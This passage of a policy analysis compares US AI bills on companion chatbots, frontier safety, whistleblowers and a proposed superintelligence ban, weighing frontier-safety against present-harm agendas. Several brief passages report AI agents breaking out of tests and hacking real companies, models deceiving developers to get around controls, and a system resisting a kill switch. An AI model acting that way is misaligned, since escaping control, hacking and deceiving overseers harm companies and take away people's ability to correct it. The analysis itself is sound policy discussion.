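By then, California legislators had passed two chatbot bills with different approaches. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, lets companies offer companion chatbots to children but requires precautions. An operator must maintain a protocol to prevent messages that encourage suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

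AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. CalMatters explained that a company would have had to show its product was safe enough before children could use it. That requirement came close to a safety test before release, though no agency would have issued a license. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday.

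Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, initially supported SB 243. They turned to AB 1064 after amendments to SB 243 that they thought conceded too much to the industry. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the weakened SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

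Newsom feared that AB 1064 would in effect ban minors from using chatbots. Bauer-Kahan answered in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill targeted the most harmful features, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would have allowed educational tools. Newsom's concern had some basis, because a chatbot that answers almost any question can probably give a harmful answer to some of them, and a company would have had difficulty proving otherwise. But SB 243 had a serious gap too, because a company owed its extra duties to minors only if it knew their ages.

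### Adam's Law

Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year. Common Sense Media first tried a ballot measure with OpenAI, the company that the Raines were suing. Other child-safety advocates, civil-society groups and technology-policy organizations objected to the measure itself and to pursuing it by ballot rather than through the ordinary legislative process. Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped the plan. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which passed the Senate 39–0.

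Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which probably includes some general-purpose products. It exempts customer-service bots, certain video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges or employers provide for their students or staff.

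From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks of each new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must also publish a child-safety policy, submit to independent audits, and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default. Before final passage, the Assembly committee considered a version with limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change.

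Child-safety measures use assessments, published policies and audits, which are also the main tools of frontier-safety laws, but apply them to harms that have already happened. These measures also cover more companies, since a small app can offer a companion chatbot without having trained one of the largest models.

New York legislators went further in June 2026, voting to prohibit companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

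### A federal ban and a federal right to sue

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, a month after the hearing. It would prohibit AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell all users that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the maximum penalty would be $100,000 and that companies would have to verify users' ages.

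The parents were present on April 30, 2026, when the Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for the bill. That agreement has not yet produced a law, and proposals to protect children have competed with one another for floor time. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had introduced a rival chatbot bill days before the vote. The House passed its own online-safety package in June, and a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals in August. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

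Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act is broader. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one causes harm. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would also restrict unconscionable liability waivers, which might include a $100 cap like the one Doe described. An organization that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

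The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. It would also cover harm that occurred before enactment if the victim sued afterward. National Law Review warned that this could raise due process and fairness questions.

| Bill | Who or what it covers | Main rules | Enforcement | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
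| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Suicide-prevention protocol; AI disclosure; extra duties toward known minors | Lawsuits by injured people | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | Companion chatbots offered to minors | No access if specified harms are foreseeable | Attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation | Vetoed October 2025 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Companion chatbots, with most duties on those open to minors | Age checks or protections for all; risk assessments; audits | Public prosecutors; injured minors and their parents (July 2026 version) | Signed September 2026; most duties begin July 2027 |
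| GUARD Act | AI companions for minors; disclosures by chatbots generally | Ban under age 18; age verification | Criminal penalties and fines | Sent to the Senate floor April 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | AI systems generally | Product liability for developers and some deployers | Lawsuits by individuals, groups, and state and federal attorneys general | Introduced September 2025; no further step by late August 2026 |

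Both federal bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

### Who supported the bills

Lists of supporters show how far the alliance extended. The table uses the Assembly committee's summary of positions on Adam's Law and the endorsements in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. An asterisk marks a group that would support the bill only if legislators amended it.

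| Camp | Adam's Law | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Mothers Against Media Addiction; Children Now; Children's Advocacy Institute*; Parent Collective* | Fairplay for Kids; Parents RISE!; ParentsSOS; Social Media Victims Law Center; National Center on Sexual Exploitation |
| AI safety | Encode | Encode |
| Civil rights | None named | None |
| Labor | None named | None |
| Technology policy, privacy and others | California Initiative for Technology & Democracy; Transparency Coalition; Oakland Privacy* | Issue One; Tech Justice Law Project; Human Line Project; Transparency Coalition; American Association for Justice; Bria AI |

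Encode signed on to both efforts. In California, an outside group that proposes a bill often becomes its official sponsor and helps draft it, as Common Sense Media did for AB 1064. Adam's Law had no outside sponsor, and no AI-safety group appears on either list as a drafter or funder. That doesn't rule out private advice or grants, which such lists don't normally include.

The alliance was therefore real but narrow. It joined Encode to parents, privacy advocates and, on the federal bill, trial lawyers, but did not visibly include the civil-rights groups and unions that have been central to the distraction critique. Those groups and unions may well have approved of the chatbot bills without signing, since an organization with a small staff can't endorse everything it likes. Unions had backed SB 1047, even though it dealt with catastrophe. Encode is also an imperfect representative of the frontier-safety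 camp, given its origins in criminal justice.

The industry's position was also mixed. TechNet, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064, as Tech Policy Press reported. Anthropic's membership doesn't prove that it opposed the bill, but a company's warnings about catastrophe evidently don't indicate what its trade association will do about chatbots.

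### Age checks, speech and privacy

A ban on companion chatbots for children requires companies to find out which users are children, which usually means checking adults too. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil-liberties and privacy groups criticized the GUARD Act's language as too broad. According to one critique in Ground News' *Senate panel advances bill to curb AI chatbot ‘companions’ for kids*, the bill could require age checks even for search engines that use AI. An adult might then have to give a company an identity document before asking a chatbot about an illness or a divorce.

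Adam's Law partly addresses this concern. A phone's operating system can send an app the user's age bracket without a name or birth date, and the app's developer can rely on it. This works less well for chatbots on websites, where the attorney general's proposed regulations would permit facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. They would not accept a user's unsupported statement of age. A company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's protections, but few will want to restrict paying adults that way. How much privacy users lose will depend heavily on whether the cryptographic methods work well enough to replace facial scans and identity cards.

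The speech objection is harder to resolve. Garcia told senators that Character.AI had claimed First Amendment protection for its chatbots' messages, an argument the court had so far rejected. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argued at the hearing that the problem was not content but functions that keep children engaged and trick them into thinking a chatbot is human. That is a good defense of rules on memory, notifications and time limits, but a weaker one of a rule against encouraging self-harm, because applying that rule requires reading what the chatbot wrote. Blumenthal's comparison with brakes has the same limit, since regulating brakes doesn't involve regulating speech.

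Children also have an interest in privacy, sometimes from their parents. The July version of Adam's Law would have required a company to notify a parent with a linked account, by default within twelve hours, when a child faced a substantial risk of harm. In the final law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify the linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A teenager with a violent parent has good reason to prefer the crisis line. Garcia told senators that parents should have a right to know when a chatbot conversation indicates danger, and in families like hers a warning might have saved a life.

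### Are children a route to other aims?

A critic could argue that frontier-safety groups use grieving parents to win powers over AI developers that the groups wanted anyway. The AI LEAD Act gives this suspicion some support. Its sponsors introduced it two weeks after the parents testified, but it would apply to AI systems generally and to injured people of any age. Encode's endorsement was about "advanced AI systems", and Issue One, which works on political reform, mentioned national security and democracy as well as children. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) made the libertarian objection that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

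The liability approach did spread to the risks that most worry frontier-safety groups. After AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, October 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). But the senators did not need children as a pretext for this bill, because the agents had attacked real companies.

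The AI LEAD Act's broad reach was also public knowledge. Hawley said when he introduced it that any consumer could sue, and Raine had told the subcommittee that he didn't want a chatbot to treat a 20-year-old as it had treated his son. How a safety group responds to a bill with no rules on catastrophic risk is a better test of its motives. Encode supported one such bill, Adam's Law, and asked legislators to strengthen it. Two other safety groups had cited children when they opposed the June 2026 preemption draft.

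There is more direct evidence that technology companies use child-safety bills for their own purposes. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their main products. The wrong-remedy argument fits that conduct better than it fits Encode's, because the companies were shaping rules that would apply to them.

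### Does child safety now crowd out bias and labor law?

Child safety could also draw lawmakers' attention away from other present harms. It offers legislators sympathetic witnesses, support from both parties and little risk of appearing to side with the wrong people. Newsom signed 13 laws to protect children from technology on a single day in September 2026, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions, had died in the Senate weeks earlier.

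Bauer-Kahan worked on both subjects, so if they competed for legislators' time and favors, her record is where that would most likely show. In 2025 her chatbot bill reached the governor, while she postponed AB 1018. In 2026 the chatbot bill she wrote with Padilla and Wicks became law, while AB 1018 failed.

Still, she had failed to pass a bill on automated decisions in 2023, before companion chatbots were a major issue in the legislature. AB 1018 also had opponents well beyond the technology industry, while the named opponents of Adam's Law were business and technology associations. A bill's backers need to call in few favors when it passes the Senate without a dissenting vote. The unions' AI bills fared well in the same month as the child-safety package. The evidence points to the number and strength of AB 1018's opponents more than to any shortage of time.

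Adam's Law also preserves a small part of the protection against algorithmic discrimination that civil-rights groups had been losing elsewhere. Colorado repealed its duty to prevent such discrimination in May 2026, and four months later California's law required chatbot companies to check for unlawful discrimination before release. The requirement covers only companion chatbots that admit children, so it does not help an adult rejected by a landlord's screening software.

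## Which transparency and workplace bills served both agendas?

The chatbot bills united the two camps around a product that had harmed identifiable children. Transparency and workplace bills rarely have such sympathetic victims, so their sponsors have had to serve both agendas in other ways. Sometimes a single provision serves both, such as a rule against firing whistleblowers, which can protect both an engineer who reports a dangerous model and one who reports a biased model. Sometimes a sponsor puts separate provisions for each camp into one bill. In other cases, the camps keep their bills separate but endorse each other's.

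Some of these arrangements are more durable than others. A provision that serves both camps is hard to remove because both would lose something. Sponsors can easily split a bill that has a separate part for each camp, as they did in July 2026 when they introduced the frontier rules of the Great American AI Act without its layoff notices. Endorsements last only as long as each camp thinks the other's bill is worth its time.

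### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are frontier AI safety laws that also drew support from outside that field. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act with legislators before signing it in December 2025, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

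The table compares the final texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Like the Great American AI Act, both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations and for a large developer at $500 million in yearly revenue. The heaviest duties fall on large developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
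| Disclosure | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report on each new model | The same, but the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail" |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks | No provision |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required |
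| Public computing | Plan for a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it | No new cluster; exempts the existing Empire AI consortium |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under both laws, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

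### What each provision offers the two camps

Disclosure helps a frontier-safety researcher more than a civil-rights lawyer. The researcher can see which dangerous capabilities a company looks for, what its tests found and whether outsiders took part. The company must also follow the framework it publishes, but it decides what goes into it because SB 53 sets no particular safety standard (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The company can also redact trade secrets.

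The lawyer benefits less from the report on each new model, which must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. If a developer warns against using its model to make hiring decisions and an employer does so anyway, the warning could help a rejected applicant's case. But neither law requires developers to report whether the model treats people differently by race, sex or age. Legislators could have required test results on this in the same report.

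Incident reporting could also serve both agendas by showing researchers how often models escape their developers' control and helping lawyers find patterns of discrimination that no single applicant can see. Colorado's first AI law applied it to bias, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit mandatory reports to "critical safety incidents". These involve death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

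That definition may be too narrow even for frontier-safety researchers. If the 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had used deception to get around the company's controls. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. Both states also exempt individual reports from public-records requests, so researchers and lawyers will have to rely on yearly summaries that don't identify the companies, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

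SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from the section, so it doesn't protect outside specialists a company hires to test its model.

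One clause clearly serves both agendas because it prohibits contracts that stop these employees from making disclosures protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of any illegal conduct. A safety engineer who comes across unlawful discrimination could therefore report it to the authorities despite a confidentiality agreement.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the AI industry did not need its own whistleblower rules, because existing law protected employees who reported illegal or unsafe conduct. They had a point about discrimination, which is already illegal, but their argument is weaker for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because releasing it may not break any law. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute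 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, although New York's general whistleblower law already covers reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety.

Outside audits could help both camps because an auditor can see what a company would rather not publish, but auditors look only for what the law tells them to look for. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents. Those audits would have checked whether developers were complying with the bill, so they would not have tested for bias. The Great American AI Act's audits had the same limitation.

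Public computing can serve both agendas. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a computing cluster for researchers and startups that cannot afford to run large models themselves. Researchers could use it to study how a model evades supervision, or to test whether a model scores thousands of otherwise identical résumés differently when the names change. The bill's sponsors noted that New York was already building a similar cluster.

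The CalCompute section also gives unions a formal role in planning a public computer, but no new power over how employers use AI. Labor organizations get three of the consortium's fourteen seats, and public-interest representatives such as consumer advocates and ethicists get three more. The consortium's plan must include ways to use the state's current public employees. But the consortium can only recommend a design, and it dissolves after submitting its report, which is due by January 1, 2027. The section takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

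### Who supported the two laws

SB 53 had three official sponsors, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025): Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters outside the AI-safety field included:

- **Labor:** the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a council of ironworkers' unions.
- **Children and families:** Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute, with Mothers Against Media Addiction added in the Assembly's list.
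- **Technology equity and privacy:** TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy.
- **Other institutions:** the University of California and the California Democratic Party.

The Senate passed its version 37–0, and the Assembly passed the final bill 45–7. Anthropic supported the bill, while TechNet, the trade association Anthropic belongs to, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

This coalition was broader than the one behind Adam's Law, and it included unions. But neither the ACLU nor the NAACP is listed as a supporter or opponent. In their letter, the Secure AI Project and its allies mentioned hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and relied mainly on the recommendations of a state report on frontier AI. In the long excerpt in the Senate analysis, they did not argue that the bill would reduce discrimination.

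SEIU California and TechEquity supported SB 53 without setting aside their own agenda, as they also sponsored AB 1018. How much safety groups helped them in return is less clear, given Inioluwa Deborah Raji's complaint about the priorities of people in AI policy. Encode later supported chatbot bills, so at least one safety group was willing to back someone else's bill, but those bills dealt with children, not employment.

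In New York, more than a hundred parents wrote to Hochul in support of the RAISE Act. Some had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots or social media. Their December 2025 letter, published by Tech Oversight (2025), gave "an AI model that encourages self-harm in minors" as an example of a catastrophic failure. The parents wrote that the bill, as legislators had passed it, would stop a company from releasing such a model until it fixed the problem.

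The parents did support the bill, but the final law lacks much of the protection they described. It has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, and it defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Chatbots that encouraged suicide in sixty separate conversations would probably not meet that definition. The bill's sponsors could fairly point to other gains. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists the new office, faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations as improvements on California's law.

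The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 gives critics some of their best evidence about what the law leaves out. It lists bias, privacy violations and workforce displacement among the harms AI has already caused, and describes loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users as less established. SB 53's safety duties address the less established risks. The law leaves out discrimination, but the legislature had a separate bill on it, AB 1018, which Bauer-Kahan pursued while chairing the same committee.

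### Three bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the best federal example of a bill that serves both agendas. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would protect people who report a violation of any federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers reports of security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

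*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes two cases that show why both camps might want such protection. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. He and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated.

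A warning about a product's effect on children would usually not describe the catastrophic danger that SB 53's whistleblower section requires. The federal bill sets no minimum number of victims, covers contractors and former employees, and applies to almost any employer, not just AI developers. It would protect a personnel manager who told a federal agency that the company's software illegally screened out older applicants. The employer might invoke the bill's exclusion for common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, but specialized hiring software doesn't fit that description well.

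Civil-rights law already prohibits employers from punishing their own employees for opposing discrimination. The bill would therefore probably add the most protection for contractors, and for engineers at software vendors whose customers make the hiring decisions. A worker who won a retaliation case would get their job back, double back pay and compensation, and no contract could waive those rights. The bill protects reports to the government or within the company but not to journalists, which is the main gap for people like Kokotajlo who want to warn the public.

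*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for it. They included the National Employment Law Project, the National Consumers League and Public Knowledge, alongside Encode, the Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Center for Democracy & Technology also signed. It had helped organize the 2024 letter asking NIST not to neglect AI's existing effects, so it could join the safety groups without changing its position.

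The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a program at the Energy Department to test the most advanced models. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also propose a permanent system of federal oversight.

Most of the bill deals with frontier-safety concerns such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries, but its list of dangers also includes serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets. In principle, one testing program could therefore serve both camps. But the Energy Department runs nuclear weapons laboratories and has far more experience with weapons than with employment discrimination. A civil-rights lawyer would want the bill to specify tests for bias and require the department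 to hire people who know how to run them.

In November 2025 Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled. The department would publish the results. Unions could use the figures to argue for retraining or limits on automation, and researchers could check them against forecasts of how quickly AI will replace human work.

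The weak point is that employers would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. A company might attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI to impress investors, or understate AI's role to avoid bad publicity. The figures would not prevent layoffs even if they were accurate.

None of the three bills has become law. The whistleblower bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). In early August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not manage to introduce a new bipartisan safety bill before the election. Like the chatbot bills, all three will lapse in early January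 unless Congress passes them first.

### What a rejected job applicant would get

Suppose many employers use a frontier model to rank applicants, and its bias against people over 40 costs 30,000 of them a job. If each loses $40,000 in pay, their losses come to $1.2 billion, which is more than the dollar threshold in SB 53. The law still would not treat this as a catastrophe, for three reasons:

- The threshold counts damage to property or loss of it, and a job that someone never got is probably not property.
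- The damage must come from a single incident, whereas these losses come from thousands of separate decisions.
- The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

The third condition would exclude the hiring tool even if the losses reached $100 billion. Many hiring tools would be excluded anyway, because they use models too small to count as frontier models.

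The applicants would therefore get some information from SB 53, such as the model's intended uses, but no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, for failures such as not publishing a framework or not following it. The RAISE Act explicitly creates no private right to sue. Both laws leave existing rights intact, so the applicants could still bring an age-discrimination case like the one against Workday.

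The whistleblower bill could indirectly help job applicants rejected by AI. In the Workday case, a protected insider might be able to tell regulators how many applicants the AI had scored. But the bill's remedies would go to the insider who suffered retaliation. Hawley and Warner's bill would count jobs replaced by AI, not applicants rejected by it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not compensate applicants for biased decisions.

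Disclosure is still valuable where a law already forbids the harm, as fair-lending law did in the Earnest case. Without such a law, or without enforcement, disclosure may only confirm that someone has been harmed. In *From Principles to Policy* (2025), J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress for "enforceable safeguards" and listed automated discrimination and workplace surveillance among the harms already occurring. SB 53 partly meets that standard for catastrophic risk, since a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined, but not for discrimination.

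Some lawmakers have proposed stronger remedies, though not in the same bill as rules on catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks. Combining the two proposals would give each camp a reason to defend the other's provisions, but it would also unite the opponents of liability with the opponents of frontier regulation.

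## What happened when a dated extinction warning took over Congress in September 2026?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. The House had only four working days left before the midterm elections. If extinction warnings push present harms off the legislative calendar, that month was a likely time for it to happen, because lawmakers were paying unusual attention to extinction and had unusually little time to legislate.

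### What Coxon claimed

Coxon's post reported what other people believed, and two current Anthropic employees confirmed that they held those beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks thought it could happen in the next few years. Their statements are good evidence that some people at Anthropic were frightened, but they gave legislators no new reason to think the fear was justified. Coxon also predicted only what "could" happen, so the prediction would not have been wrong if humanity survived the decade.

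Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the deflection argument, that company insiders talk about extinction for profit. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, so a critic could more easily suspect their motives.

The dated warning affected Congress's schedule less than the reaction to it might suggest. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI. But Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, called AI a top priority for "the next Congress", which would not meet until January. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the issue urgent.

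A senior Democrat, the ranking member (the top member from the minority party) of a House or Senate committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker still thought Congress needed to understand AI better. In this case, the implausible date hurt Coxon's credibility without discrediting AI regulation in general.

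### A kill switch and a select committee

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the moment to promote a bill he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into any AI system. Moran responded cautiously to the warnings, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for deliberate policymaking.

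A kill switch would do little about most present harms. A landlord can already stop using a biased screening program, and doing so doesn't compensate the people it rejected. A kill switch would also be a limited remedy for loss of control, because the most dangerous system could prevent people from using it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee to study AI issues that span the Senate's permanent committees. His letter to Senate leaders, described in his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, followed the news of Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. Gallego wanted the committee to examine AI's effects on workers, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and energy, as well as the risk of extinction. It would have subpoena power and recommend legislation. He argued that Congress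 could act without settling experts' disagreements about "timelines or probabilities".

An extinction warning led to a proposal that, as written, called for more hearings on nearly the whole present-harms agenda. Lieu had privately suggested a similar panel to House Democratic leaders, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for one on September 29 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

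Some House members disliked the idea because the panel might intrude on their own committees' subjects. The anonymous ranking member supported it, saying it would be "a waste" for committee staff to learn a great deal about AI if a select committee could "do that work for me". That reasoning should worry civil-rights groups, because the permanent committees write the laws on lending, housing and employment. If they leave AI to a select committee that spends its first year on extinction, there could be nobody qualified to draft a bill on hiring software. The panel's effect on the present-harms agenda would therefore depend on its hearing schedule and on whether other committees kept their own experts.

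### Three progressive responses

The warnings divided people on the left who shared a distrust of AI companies. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called the reaction "mass panic" and asked why Congress didn't simply use existing laws.

Wimbish and Dayen also suspected that AI companies wanted to slow down more because of their high spending than because of any concern about safety. The weekend after Coxon's post, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety, and Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow its pace. Amodei suggested letting the largest companies coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen saw signs of a cartel, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly already setting up an organization to write their own standards.

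Their concern about coordination is reasonable, because a company under financial strain would benefit if all its rivals slowed down too, but that motive explains Amodei's essay better than Coxon's resignation. Regulators can already use antitrust law against a cartel, and the victim of a cyberattack can sue, but those laws don't generally let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model before it causes damage, and suing afterward would be useless if the damage were extinction. The case for relying on existing law is much stronger for harms such as biased lending, provided that Congress leaves the relevant laws in force.

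Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, shared the magazine's distrust but wanted new rules. Its director, Evan Greer, argued in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people should believe the executives, despite their self-interest, when they say their technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done "while also preventing future harm". She also wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid rules that would undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

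Greer, like Okezue Bell at the Senate forum in 2023, wanted Congress to work on both kinds of risk. A committee can't decide which bill to take up first from that position alone, but it can judge bills by her conditions. A rule that only three companies could afford to follow would not meet them, even if it made extinction less likely.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, treated the executives' warnings as an admission. He told reporters that if they were losing control of their products, it was "irresponsible" to let them make those products more advanced. Sanders used the warnings to justify one of the harshest AI bills any member of Congress had proposed, whereas critics who make the deflection argument expect extinction talk to protect companies from regulation.

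### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, five days before Coxon's post. Coxon's warning can't have inspired the bill, though it may have won it more attention. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they cited the summer's break-ins by AI agents and the use of AI to create new viruses, and accused companies of failing to back up earlier promises to pause if their technology became unsafe. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

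The sponsors released the details on September 23. As Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize it, the bill would:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models;
- create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
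- punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with the "corporate death penalty";
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

Developers would have to submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That amounts to licensing, the most demanding measure on the frontier-safety agenda.

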